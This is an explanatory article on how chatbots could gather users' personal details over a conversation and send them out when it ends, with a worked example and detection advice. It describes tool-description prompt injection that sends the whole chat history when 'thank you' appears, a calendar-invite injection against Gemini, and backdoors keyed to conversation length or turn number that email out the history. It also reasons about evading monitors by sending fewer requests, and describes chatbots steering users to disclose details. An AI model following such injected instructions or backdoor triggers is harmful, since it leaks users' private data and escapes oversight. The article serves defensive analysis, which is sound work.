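# Chatbots that collect personal data during a conversation and send it at the end: how it works and how to detect it

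## What it means for a chatbot to collect first and send at the end

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, which computes a likely continuation of the text it receives. People tell chatbots a lot about themselves, often in passing, because personal details improve the answers to questions about things like a tax form or a rash. In security, exfiltration means moving data to a recipient who has no right to it. In end-of-conversation exfiltration, software gathers personal details throughout a conversation and sends them once, when the conversation ends or seems to end.

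Intruders did much the same with stolen files long before chatbots. *Data Staged*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes gathering data in one place before sending them, which reduces the number of connections to the attacker's server and the chance of detection. On an ordinary network, the intruder has to find the files and copy them somewhere without being noticed. A chat application does most of this gathering in normal operation because of how it passes input to its model.

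### How a chat application works

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, as OpenAI's *Conversation state* explains, so the application either resends the earlier messages with each new one or has OpenAI's servers store and supply them. The text that the model receives for a reply is the context window. A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply, and a session runs from the first message until the application closes the conversation. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the input for each turn as all the previous history plus the current message. The window also holds the operator's standing instructions, any documents, and the definitions and results of tools. The largest windows among Anthropic's models hold a million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word).

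The model only produces text. To do anything else, such as send an email or fetch a web page, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs (arguments). The application around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the context window. The application can also log the request, ask the user first, or refuse, so it is the natural place to put defenses.

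Many tools belong to outside companies, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting them. The project reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The chat application, called the host, opens a connector, called the client, for each outside server that offers tools. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The application puts the descriptions into the context window, and when the model chooses a tool, the client sends the call to the server. Under MCP's design principles, the full conversation history stays with the host, and a server receives only the context it needs (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026).

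Since its July 2026 release, the protocol has had no built-in sessions. Each request is sent separately, and a server that needs to link several calls issues an identifier, which the model returns as an ordinary argument. This helps defenders a little because the identifier appears in the call log. A server that requires a login could presumably also link calls by account.

Applications also keep records after the model replies. OpenAI saves each response for 30 days unless the developer switches this off, and it keeps stored conversations without that limit. Many applications add a memory, a store of facts about the user that the model can look up. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes a typical memory tool, which returns the user's name, location, contact details and conversation history. A thief who gains access to such a store may get details the user mentioned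 weeks ago.

### An example conversation

Suppose a woman named Dana Whitlock asks a chatbot about a hospital bill. She, her employer and everything else in the table are invented.

| Turn | What the user writes | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what a "facility fee" on a hospital bill is | Nothing that identifies her |
| 2 | Asks whether $1,840 is a normal charge for a scan | The amount |
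| 3 | Wants a letter to the billing office, signed Dana Whitlock | Name |
| 4 | Asks whether the hospital in Millbrook offers financial aid | Town |
| 5 | Mentions that her insurance comes through her job at Harlan Freight | Employer |
| 6 | Explains that the scan was for Crohn's disease and that the insurer refused to pay | Diagnosis |
| 7 | Asks how long an appeal takes | Nothing new |
| 8 | Reports that the hospital's website declined her card, which ends in 4417 | Card problem |
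| 9 | Asks for a shorter version of the letter | Nothing new |
| 10 | Thanks the chatbot and writes that this is everything | That she is about to leave |

Dana has a reason for each of these messages. By turn 8, she has also given away five details that a fraudster would want together: her name, town, employer, diagnosis and card problem. Turn 10 reveals nothing about her, but software can use it as the signal to send the data, and researchers have used a user's "thank you" in this way.

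### Collecting, holding and sending

The theft has three stages. In the collecting stage, the user shares personal details, either unprompted or because the chatbot asks for them. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, a 2025 study with human participants, found that chatbots built to draw out personal details obtained significantly more of them than benign chatbots did.

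Chatbots differ from the older kind of theft in how the data is held. At turn 10 the application sends the model turns 1 to 9 along with Dana's thanks, because the model needs them to answer sensibly. The diagnosis from turn 6 is therefore already in the model's input when something makes it misbehave at turn 10. Nobody has to write a hidden file, open a database or send anything in the meantime, so a defender who searches for a secret store of stolen data may find none. The conversation also fits easily in the model's context window, since 3,000 words is about 4,000 tokens, or 2% of a 200,000-token window.

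When a very long conversation nears the limit of the context window, the application can have the model summarize it and replace the original messages with the summary. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* calls this compaction. A summary might well keep Dana's diagnosis but drop the last digits of her card. The original messages may still be stored elsewhere. On paid plans for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, the application preserves the full chat history even after summarizing the earlier parts, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans*.

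A chatbot's context window retains the personal data a user shares during a conversation, but only a party with access to that window can rely on it instead of separate storage. A tool server that receives only the calls made to it has to store the data itself.

In the sending stage, the chatbot transmits the data through an outbound request, which is any message from its systems to a computer outside them. Emails, web searches and calls to remote tools are all outbound requests, and legitimate chatbots make them routinely.

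### Who the thief could be

The chatbot's operator, the company that runs it, sees everything Dana types because her messages pass through its application on the way to the model. A dishonest operator can send her data from its server to another when the session ends or hours later, and her browser will show only its usual traffic to the usual address. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) measured 20 chatbots and shows some of what a user's own traffic can reveal. It found connections to 47 outside companies during normal chats, and 73 of the 178 pairings of a chatbot with an outside domain were for advertising. Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no outside companies. The study also found that ChatGPT sent analytics data to its own domain, chatgpt.com.

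None of this is evidence of theft, but it does mean that a user cannot rule out wrongdoing by watching the network. Connections to outside addresses are too common to be suspicious, and even if there are none, the operator could still forward the data from its own servers. Evidence of dishonesty would be in the operator's server logs, database exports and contracts with whoever receives the data. An auditor, a regulator or an employee may get to see those, but a user like Dana will not.

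A tool supplier starts with access to much less data. If Dana's chatbot uses an outside tool that explains billing terms, the supplier's server might receive "facility fee" at turn 1 and never learn of the diagnosis. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools, likewise reports that a tool can send a user's prompts to a remote server provided that it receives them as arguments. A tool that runs on the same machine as the chatbot can also save what it receives to a local file for later, or read existing files, including the chatbot's memory.

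The weak point in this arrangement is the tool description. The application loads it into the context window when it connects to the server, before anyone has called the tool, and the model may follow instructions that the supplier has placed in it. Trail of Bits found in *Jumping the line* that Claude Desktop and the other applications it tested did follow such instructions, even while working with other suppliers' tools. A supplier can therefore have the model collect data that the supplier's own server was never supposed to see, so the rule that conversation history stays with the host protects less than it appears to. The MCP project tells hosts to distrust descriptions from untrusted servers and to get the user's consent before exposing data, but it concedes that the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles.

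Platforms can enforce some rules by deciding which tools to list. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* for ChatGPT's add-on directory forbid tools from requesting the full conversation history or accumulated context, reconstructing the chat log, or having hidden side effects. A reviewer can check a tool's input fields against the first of these rules in a few minutes. Hidden side effects are harder to check because they happen on the supplier's own server. On the chatbot's side, a dishonest supplier leaves traces in the wording of the tool's description and in the arguments recorded in the call log. The description can change after approval, so Trail of Bits recommends an alert whenever it does.

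The thief may also be someone who only wrote a text that the chatbot will read. In prompt injection, a web page or document contains words that the model should treat as data but follows as instructions. The writer of the page can't see the conversation and depends on the model to find the data and send them. But if Dana's chatbot opens such a page while answering her question about appeals at turn 7, it can still use everything from turns 1 to 6, because all of it is in the context window. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) tested this kind of attack with fictitious personal data in a chatbot's memory and page text that a human visitor would not notice. Chatbots often rejected a direct request to leak the data through a web address, so the attack needed a further step to get around the refusal. An investigator can find the injected text if the application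 keeps a record of what the model received. A record of only what appeared on Dana's screen would not include it.

That leaves the supplier of the model. A backdoor is behavior that someone has trained into a model and that appears only under a hidden condition, the trigger. Zhang and Pei built a model of this kind, for others to download and run, and Zhang and Pei report that it could read a user's stored details and send them out through ordinary-looking tool calls. The supplier of a downloaded model has no server between Dana and her chatbot, so the data can get out only through a tool that the application has made available. Centrally hosted services with strict lists of permitted connections are less exposed, as the two researchers acknowledge. For an investigator this is probably the hardest of the four cases, because there is no planted page or odd description to find, only the numbers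 that make up the model. The evidence consists of behavior: a look into memory, or a request to an unfamiliar address, that nothing in Dana's questions called for. (A company that hosts its model for other businesses is in a different position. It receives the context window with each request and can see nearly as much as an operator.)

### Sending after every turn, or once

A thief who can reach Dana's context window and wants all five details would make ten outbound requests by sending after every turn, five by sending only when she reveals one of the details, and one by waiting until the end. Fewer requests appeal to a thief because they give a monitor fewer chances to notice. If a monitor has a one-in-twenty chance of noticing any given request, and the chances are independent, the probability that it notices at least one of *n* requests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 40% for ten requests,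 23% for five and 5% for one. These figures are only illustrative. Real requests are not independent, since a monitor that misses the first of ten similar requests may miss the rest too, while one that counts repeats will catch them sooner. A single large transfer may also stand out more than a small one.

The single transfer also yields a better record, because one request at the end can carry the name, the diagnosis, the employer and the card problem already joined together. A thief who forwards each message separately has to match the fragments up afterwards, since turn 6 by itself mentions Crohn's disease without identifying the speaker. The thief could instead send the whole history after every turn, but in a ten-turn conversation that means transmitting 55 turns' worth of text to steal ten.

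However, an attacker who waits until the end risks getting nothing. If Dana shuts her laptop after turn 8, an attacker who sends data after every turn has all five details, while one who waits has none. If a filter starts blocking the destination at turn 5, the first attacker still has her name and town, but the second gets nothing because the only request, at turn 10, is blocked. Waiting also gives up any influence over the conversation. In Zhang and Pei's attack, the data leave while the user is still talking, and the attacker's server uses its answers to steer the conversation toward further disclosures. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that a backdoored model can take data, but much weaker evidence that anyone would choose to delay sending it.

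The trade-off affects the four thieves differently. An operator has the record whether or not Dana says goodbye, and can pass it on at any time. Each call to a remote tool already sends data to its supplier, so there is nothing to postpone unless the model saves up the details for one last call. The writer of an injected text and the supplier of a backdoored model are the ones who risk missing the end of the conversation.

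## How a conversation comes to hold more than any single message

How much a thief gains by waiting depends on when people reveal personal details. Some of the best evidence comes from conversations that users made public themselves. ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot let users create a web link to a conversation, and in 2025 some users were dismayed to learn that search engines had indexed many of these links. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 100,342 such conversations collected in August 2025, about 87% of them from ChatGPT.

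### What people disclose, and when

The researchers kept only the users' side of each conversation. A program searched it for items with a fixed form, such as email addresses and card numbers, and a language model then looked for details that depend on context, such as a diagnosis or a job. Together they flagged 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%. Locations accounted for 39% of the disclosures, profile details such as names and employers for 25%, and health and financial details for about 4% each.

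The 8.1% is probably too low, perhaps by a lot. Three privacy experts read a sample of 200 conversations to check the software. It had marked 117 of them as clean, but the experts found personal details in 31 of those. If the 117 were typical, the software missed personal details in about a quarter of the conversations it marked as clean. It also flagged too many locations and missed many jobs and employers, so the true share of locations is likely smaller than 39%. It ignored uploaded files, which included CVs and medical prescriptions, and it had no categories for religion, politics or sexual orientation. The researchers argue that people disclose even more in conversations they never share, which seems likely but cannot be tested with a sample of shared conversations.

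Longer conversations contained disclosures more often. Half of the users in the sample typed 335 characters or fewer, about a few sentences. The researchers split long conversations into chunks of about 15,000 characters. Of the 2,036 conversations that needed more than one chunk, 20% contained a disclosure, about two and a half times the overall rate. The rate was often above 30% for conversations with more than six chunks, and often near or above 50% for those with more than twelve.

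A constant risk per chunk would produce a rise at least as steep as this one, which Mollaeefar and colleagues interpret as a risk that accelerates with length. Among conversations that fit into a single chunk, 7.9% contained a disclosure. If every further chunk carried the same independent chance, 39% of six-chunk conversations and 63% of twelve-chunk conversations would contain one. The length figures are therefore not evidence that people grow careless as they go on. Longer conversations are still more likely to contain a disclosure, and so to be worth stealing.

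In long conversations, most disclosures came near the end. The researchers located 1,182 disclosures in the 407 long conversations that contained any, and divided each conversation into quarters by the number of user messages. The first three quarters held 12.6%, 12.1% and 15.3% of the disclosures, and the last held 60%, so a thief who sent the data three-quarters of the way through would have missed most of it. High-risk disclosures, typically a name or email address next to something sensitive, were a little less concentrated at the end, with 54% in the last quarter.

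Users may share personal data late in a conversation because they have come to trust a chatbot that has been helpful for an hour, much as people confide more in an acquaintance over time. Mollaeefar and colleagues discuss this idea but concede that the structure of the task could explain the pattern equally well. Someone who wants a letter to a landlord might spend most of the conversation on the argument and supply the names and addresses when the draft is ready. Only experiments that vary the conversation could separate the two explanations.

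The 60% figure should also be read with caution. One conversation can contain several disclosures, so a few very long conversations may strongly affect the total (the longest contained 941,243 characters of user text). The quarters are measured in messages, not words, so a user who pastes a long document near the end will add many details at once. Most importantly, the figure describes only the longest 2% of the sample. Dana's ten short messages about her hospital bill resemble the other 98%, for which the study reports no timing, and she had revealed four of her five details by turn 6. Waiting may therefore gain a chatbot many more details in a very long conversation, but hardly any in a short one.

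### Chatbots that ask for personal details

The shared conversations were with ordinary chatbots, which had no instructions to collect anything. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that did have such instructions. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 502 after removing those who failed attention checks or barely used the chatbot. The researchers told participants at first only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot, and explained its full purpose at the end.

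Each participant talked with one of twelve chatbots, assigned at random. Each chatbot paired one of four sets of instructions with one of three freely downloadable models: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), and a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. The instructions were in the system prompt, the text an operator places before every conversation. Setting up such a chatbot therefore requires no model training and little technical skill.

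| Chatbot | What its instructions asked for | Personal details it obtained | How participants saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Normal conversation | Close to none in most conversations | Low risk, few unnecessary questions |
| Direct | A request for personal details in every exchange | The most, level with the user-benefit chatbot | Too many questions, higher risk, less trust |
| User-benefit | A useful answer first, then a request for details | The most, level with the direct chatbot | Too many questions, higher risk, less trust than in the ordinary chatbot |
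| Reciprocal | A useful answer, sympathy, relatable stories and promises of confidentiality, along with the request | Fewer than those two, but significantly more than the ordinary chatbot | The least risky of the three malicious chatbots, with no significant difference in trust from the ordinary one |

More than 90% of the participants who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed something personal. They most often shared their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), a press release about the experiment, reports an increase in disclosure of up to 12.5 times. It does not specify which chatbots that figure compares, and the text of the paper gives no such multiple. A ratio is also a poor measure because people typically told the ordinary chatbot close to nothing,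 so a tiny change in that amount would greatly change the ratio.

A separate group of 50 people saw a web form that invited them to share details in return for a more personal conversation. Only 12 entered anything. Three filled in every field, and all three gave false information. With the largest model, by contrast, participants answered 84% of the user-benefit chatbot's requests for personal details and 88% of the reciprocal chatbot's. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because the form was labelled entirely optional and the chatbots had no instruction to say the same of their questions. Even so, people seem to find a question in conversation harder to ignore than an empty field on a form.

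The amount of personal data collected also depended on the model. The large Llama obtained significantly more than either small model, although participants complained that it asked several questions at once. The Mistral model tended to ask for details in the first two or three exchanges and then go back to answering questions, which probably explains why it obtained the least.

### Trust and truthful answers

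The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most data, but some of it was false. Zhan and colleagues could check some answers against the basic facts Prolific holds about its members. They confirmed that 40 participants had given false details, of whom 33 had talked with the direct or user-benefit chatbot, 4 with the reciprocal one and 3 with the ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot rarely asked for anything, so its users had few chances to lie. A smaller set of true details may well be more useful to a fraudster than a larger set that includes an invented name and the wrong age.

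The participants' comments suggest that the difference came from how well the questions fit the conversation. One person asked the user-benefit chatbot for advice about changing jobs and objected when it wanted a name and age, since those had nothing to do with finding work. A participant who used the direct chatbot wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Such discomfort appeared in about a third of the conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the user-benefit chatbot. No participant reported it with the reciprocal chatbot, whose questions followed from what the person had just said, although a few found its sympathetic stories fake.

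Participants judged the chatbot by whether its questions suited the conversation, which is a sensible way to assess politeness but reveals little about where the data go. The reciprocal chatbot promised confidentiality as part of its method, and people had no way to check the promise. An operator who waits for users to complain would hear about the two clumsier chatbots but probably not about the one that obtained the most honest answers. The sample was chosen to detect medium-sized differences, so a small loss of trust in the reciprocal chatbot could have gone undetected.

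People might behave differently outside a study. Participants received $4 for about 20 minutes, had each completed at least 500 earlier tasks on Prolific, and may have trusted the chatbot because a university ran it. Zhan and colleagues reply that many participants lied about facts Prolific already held, which suggests they treated the chatbot as a stranger. This is a fair answer, but the experiment covered a single session, so we can't tell from it what people would reveal to a chatbot they had used for months.

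The comparison with the ordinary chatbot is harder to apply to real life. Participants could talk about whatever they liked, and many presumably had no pressing problem to solve. Dana has one, and she volunteers all five details without being asked. A malicious chatbot would have less left to obtain from someone like her, so the experiment may well overstate the difference that malicious instructions make. The experiment also covered only the collection of data. The researchers kept every conversation on their university's computers, and their results don't show when a chatbot would send the data.

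### How separate details identify a person

A detail can be sensitive without revealing whom it concerns. In one of the shared conversations, a 50-year-old man gave his weight, listed his medication for cholesterol and blood pressure, and asked what might be causing his heartburn, nausea and shoulder pain. Mollaeefar and colleagues report that their software gave this the highest score for sensitivity and the lowest for identifiability. Thousands of men would match the description, but far fewer would if he had added his town and employer ten messages later.

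This effect is called aggregation. In an invented town of 100,000 people with ages spread evenly over 80 years, for example, there are about 29,200 possible dates of birth and twice as many combinations of birth date and sex. A resident therefore shares her combination with about 1.7 others on average, and has roughly an 18% chance of sharing it with nobody. If she also names an employer with 500 staff in the town, the chance that any of the others works there is only about 1%, so the three details together almost always identify her.

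Dana never gives her date of birth, but other combinations of details can also identify her. Suppose Harlan Freight has 300 employees in Millbrook and one person in 300 has Crohn's disease. About one of those employees would be expected to have it. Dana mentions the town at turn 4, the company at turn 5 and the disease at turn 6, so a monitor that examined each message alone would find nothing that points to a particular person.

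To get from the combination to a name, a thief still needs another source that lists the same details. Employers appear on professional networking sites and birth dates in many public and commercial records, but diagnoses mostly appear in neither. One of Dana's colleagues might recognize her immediately from turns 4 to 6, while a stranger could be left with a list of 300 employees. Mollaeefar and colleagues, who cite Latanya Sweeney's research on linking datasets, give the example of a ZIP code, an age and an employer, all of which a stranger could look up. Often the thief doesn't need another source because the user gives a name, as Dana does when she signs her letter at turn 3. Names were the second most common item that the software detected in the shared conversations, after addresses.

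Zhan and colleagues encountered the problem of aggregation when they considered publishing their participants' conversations. The participants had agreed to publication if the text was anonymized first. The researchers could easily replace an address with a placeholder, but had difficulty removing a life story. They give the invented example of someone who finished a doctorate in 2015, became an assistant professor in 2018, started a popular online course in 2020 and moved to a company in 2023. A patient search of professional profiles might identify that person without a name. The researchers decided not to publish the conversations. They did not measure how many of their participants a stranger could have identified.

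Vague answers offer some protection, but perhaps less than people expect. Some participants gave an age range or said only that they came from a small city. Zhan and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models inferred people's location, income, age and sex from their writing. A thief with the whole conversation could ask a model to do the same, and it would have more text to draw on than any single message provides.

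### Steering the talk toward missing details

Unlike the chatbots in that experiment, which asked for personal details in general, Zhang and Pei's backdoored model is designed to work through a list. Their attack, Back-Reveal, begins when a user's question contains certain specialist words, such as the names of a drug and a type of care. The model sends the user's stored details to the attacker's server, which compares them with a list of wanted fields, such as location, email address and age, to find which are missing. The server then returns a passage that is relevant to the user's question and also touches on a missing field, which prompts the model to ask the user about it.

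One of their examples involves a woman whose mother has Alzheimer's disease. According to the server's passage, the cost of care varies by region and insurance, and the chatbot asks where she lives and what insurance her mother has. In the next exchange it asks about her working hours and whether she prefers phone or email. Then it asks about long-term care insurance and power of attorney. A conscientious adviser might ask all these questions, and the answers would improve the advice. For examples like this, the two researchers had a language model play the user with an invented identity.

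After the first exchange, the user's messages need not contain any trigger words. The server includes new ones in its passages, the chatbot repeats them in its replies, and those replies stay in the context window for the next turn. A defender who searches only the user's latest message may therefore miss the words that triggered the behavior.

Zhang and Pei estimate that after five turns such an attack would collect about 7.8 of 10 profile fields from a fully cooperative user. They also vary the chance that, at each turn, the user stays engaged and the trigger remains active. The estimate falls to about 5.2 fields when that chance is 0.75, 2.6 when it is 0.5, and 0.8 when it is 0.25.

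The two researchers calculated these figures from success rates they had measured separately, assuming that each successful turn yields up to two new fields. They describe the first figure as an upper bound, but even that may be too high, because the paper's own formula and rates give only about 5 to 6.5 fields at full cooperation. The exact numbers therefore deserve little weight, but the steep decline is believable, since a user who changes the subject or stops replying cuts off everything that would have followed. The only evidence here on how real people respond comes from the other experiment, where participants answered more than four-fifths of the requests from the two chatbots that its researchers checked. That rate can't be put directly into the calculation, which also depends on whether the trigger survives, but it suggests that a well-phrased question usually gets an answer.

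Most of the defenses Zhang and Pei propose apply to outbound requests or the tools that make them. Back-Reveal has to make such a request at every successful turn, because the server needs the result of each question to select the next one.

Zhan's chatbots, however, asked their questions because of a standing instruction, with no outside server to advise them. Training can have a similar effect. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Shang and Zhang, 2026) demonstrates this with counseling chatbots. The researchers added a small number of doctored dialogues to the training data of two models. A trigger in a user's message then led the models to steer the conversation over many turns toward a form of counseling that the attacker preferred. The models kept steering when users gave varied replies, and the attacker did not have to intervene again.

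Xia's models promoted advice and did not ask for personal details, so they are only indirect evidence. Still, a model that can keep promoting a recommendation for fifteen turns could presumably keep asking for the details missing from a list and contact the attacker only at the last turn. None of these experiments tested a chatbot that asks for details throughout a conversation and sends them only once.

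## How software decides that a conversation is ending

A language model has no built-in way to detect that a conversation has ended. It runs only when the application sends it a request, so if a user closes her laptop after turn 8, the model doesn't run again. Its last chance to send her data was its reply at turn 8, when nothing in the conversation showed that it was about to end.

Software that waits for the end of a conversation has to infer it from other signals. Some are in the text that the model receives, such as a polite closing phrase or the length of the conversation. Others are events that the application can detect, such as a closed window or a long silence. Any of these signals can fail to appear, in which case no data is sent, or can appear before the user has finished. An early transfer contains only part of the data, and sending the rest later loses the advantage of using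 a single request.

Someone who writes a prompt injection or supplies a backdoored model has to infer from the conversation's text that it is ending. The operator, or anyone with software on the user's device, can use the application's events. A remote tool server has difficulty using either, because it receives only the calls made to it and MCP no longer has sessions whose closing would show that the user has left.

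### Closing phrases

*How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (Trail of Bits, April 2025) shows a closing phrase used as a trigger. Trail of Bits wrote a description for a tool that posed as a spelling and compliance checker. Once a user connects the tool's server, the model has an instruction to pass the tool the entire conversation when the words "thank you" appear. The user never has to ask for a spelling check. When the phrase appears, the model writes a tool call with every message so far as its argument, and the application sends it to the server.

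Trail of Bits chose the phrase because it is so common. The company also points out that a tool that waits for a trigger will stay hidden longer than one that steals data on every call. An attacker could use a different trigger, such as a number in the format of a bank account, to pick out valuable conversations whether or not they are ending. Trail of Bits reports no success rate, so the demonstration shows that a model can follow such an instruction but not how often one would.

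The condition also covered much more than a user's farewell, because the phrase could appear anywhere in the conversation, including in the results of other tools. Suppose Dana's chatbot follows the instruction exactly. At turn 3 it drafts her a letter to the billing office, which very likely ends by thanking the reader. At turn 4 the model finds the phrase in its own letter and sends her name and town, before she has mentioned her employer or her diagnosis. Because the letter stays in the context window, the model would send the growing history again at every later turn. The thief would eventually get everything, but waiting for the end of the conversation was supposed to avoid these repeated requests.

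A trigger that responds only to the user's own thanks would match the end of a conversation better. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz, 2024) analyzed about 295,000 English conversations recorded on a free chatbot website between April and August 2023. Users who thanked the chatbot typically did so in their last message. The likelihood of thanks rose from the first turn to the second and again by the fourth, then stopped rising.

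Many people leave without saying goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewells, such as "goodbye" and "gtg". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, 11.5% of 20,810 with the wellness app Flourish, and 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier experiment on loneliness. A trigger based on these farewells would have missed more than three-quarters of the conversations in each set. The true miss rate is probably higher, because these figures include farewells anywhere in a conversation, not only at the end. A list that included thanks would catch more.

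Farewells became more common as conversations grew longer, and exceeded 50% among the most engaged users. This helps a data thief, because longer conversations are more likely to contain personal details. But all three datasets came from chatbots that people use for company, and people may well be less likely to say goodbye to a chatbot that helps them with a task such as filling in a tax form.

Recognizable endings are much more common when the task has an end. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Power Chatbots for Collecting User Self-Reported Data*, a 2023 study of chatbots that asked a set list of questions, 75.7% of conversations came to a natural close. Participants abandoned nearly half of the other 91 conversations without any obvious error by the chatbot. Twice the chatbot did not detect that the conversation was over and restarted from the first question.

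A conversation may continue even after a clear goodbye. *Everything Counts* (2025) includes a transcript of a man who says goodbye to a voice robot three times before he leaves the room, partly because the robot answers his second farewell by asking whether he has to go. In *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017), human workers who wrote a chat assistant's replies also often could not tell whether a user had finished. One user, who wanted diet tips after dental surgery, answered the closing question by asking about cold pumpkin congee. According to the study, some users didn't know either.

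Legitimate applications handle this uncertainty by asking the user. *Tartan* (2018), a voice chatbot on Amazon's platform, used a script to check whether the user wanted to stop, alongside Amazon's own classifier, which ended the conversation immediately. Some companion apps use the goodbye to keep people talking. De Freitas and his coauthors sent 1,200 farewells to six such apps and received emotionally manipulative replies, such as appeals to guilt, to 37% of them. In their experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. If an app like that sent its data at the first goodbye, it could miss much of the conversation that followed.

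A trigger phrase can also delay an action without signaling that the conversation is ending. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) showed this with Google's Gemini assistant. The researchers hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, which the assistant read when the user asked about upcoming events. The instructions were to act only when the user typed an ordinary reply. These replies included thanks, but also "sure", which people mostly write in the middle of a conversation.

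These demonstrations show that an injected instruction could stay inactive in a commercial assistant until a later turn. They are not evidence of data collection over a conversation, since the actions included operating smart-home devices and opening a video call. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which reviews the attack, cautions that the instruction may not activate, because the assistant first has to retrieve the invitation.

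A defender has a fair chance of finding this sort of trigger, because someone had to write the condition down. It will be in a tool description or in a document the model has read, and a spelling checker has no good reason to mention courtesy phrases or to require the whole conversation. The call log may also show an unusually long argument right after a user's thanks. (A phrase trained into the model leaves only the log to search.)

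### Conversation length

A backdoor can also respond to the length of a conversation, which grows whether or not anyone says goodbye. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built such backdoors in *MetaBackdoor*. A language model needs word order to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so its calculations include the position of every token. The length of the input therefore affects those calculations, and training can link a certain length to a hidden behavior.

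To check that length was the cause, the researchers took texts of 30 to 60 tokens, too short to activate a backdoor set at 90, and tripled the spacing between the positions that the model used, without changing a word. The backdoored answer then appeared every time. Before the change it had appeared 24.2% of the time, which was how often it was the natural answer. Adding blank tokens that the model ignored made no difference. Searching the conversation for suspicious words would therefore find nothing.

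In the experiment closest to end-of-conversation exfiltration, a simulated user had an ordinary conversation of several turns with a backdoored model. Once the conversation passed a certain length, the model was supposed to write a call to an email tool with the conversation history as the message.

| Length of the conversation | Trials | Trials in which the call contained the history |
|---|---|---|
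| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37.0% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75.0% |

The 75% rate comes from 24 of 32 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 87%. Wen and colleagues counted a leak as correct if its first 30 tokens matched the real conversation, so a leak counted as correct may not have contained the whole history. They also did not assume that an application would carry out the call. They describe the result as a proof of concept, not a guaranteed way to steal data, which seems right.

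The larger problem for a thief is that most conversations today continue well past 700 tokens. Chatbot replies in *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a collection of real conversations, average between about 480 and 810 tokens, so a conversation would usually pass 700 tokens by the second turn. At that point Dana has mentioned a hospital charge of $1,840 but nothing that identifies her. The operator's standing instructions and the tool definitions also count toward the length, and in some applications they would exceed 700 tokens before the user typed anything.

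An attacker could set the threshold higher, but would then miss the shorter conversations. A threshold of 1,000 tokens would miss over 90% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the 2023 collection that Schneider and colleagues used, and nearly 60% of those in another collection, WildChat. It would also be reached far too early in *ThoughtTrace*, where conversations mostly run from 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and some exceed 10,000.

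The threshold is also inexact. In a related experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a model to reveal its operator's instructions once the input reached 64 tokens. It did so in 15% of trials at 60 tokens and did not reach 100% until 67. Every reply after the threshold is also past it, so a model with this kind of backdoor might repeat the tool call each time. Both faults help a defender, who could compare similar conversations of different lengths and look for a sudden change in behavior. In the call log, the backdoor would appear as a tool call that contains the conversation but was not requested by the user or by any text in the context window.

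### Turn number

The number of turns is a different signal from the length of the text, because ten short messages can take up less space than two long ones. Chat models do not receive a turn number, but the application's formatting separates the messages, and a model can learn to respond to that pattern. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that is active from the ninth turn onward.

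Across four freely available models, the backdoor activated on an average of 98.10% of the intended turns, and the models behaved normally on 99.96% of the others. On two collections of conversations unlike those used in training, the figures were 91.73% and 98.95%. In a separate test on one of the models, the researchers varied the input length. At the ninth turn, the backdoor activated in about 97% to 99% of cases whether the input averaged 1,842 or 3,885 tokens. At the eighth turn, with an average of 3,842 tokens, the model behaved normally 99.84% of the time.

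These rates are much higher than those for the email call in *MetaBackdoor*, but the task was easier because the model only had to print a fixed sentence announcing that it had a backdoor. Lu and colleagues did not test whether a model could accurately copy a conversation into a tool call, which is harder. Their results are strong evidence that a model can count turns, but they only weakly support the idea that it could steal a conversation at the right turn.

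Counting turns accurately is also different from knowing when a conversation will end. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports the lengths of conversations that people shared from several chatbots:

| Chatbot | Average number of turns | Median |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7.5 | 3 |
| Gemini | 11.2 | 3 |
| Grok | 6.2 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 1.6 | 1 |

The averages are far above the medians because a few conversations are very long. At least half of the conversations with each chatbot ended by the third turn, so a backdoor set for the ninth would not have activated in them. Customer-service chats are similarly short. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a sample of 4,000 in which the median was three user turns, the 95th percentile was ten, and 24.3% of chats had only one. A ninth-turn trigger would presumably miss the great majority of these.

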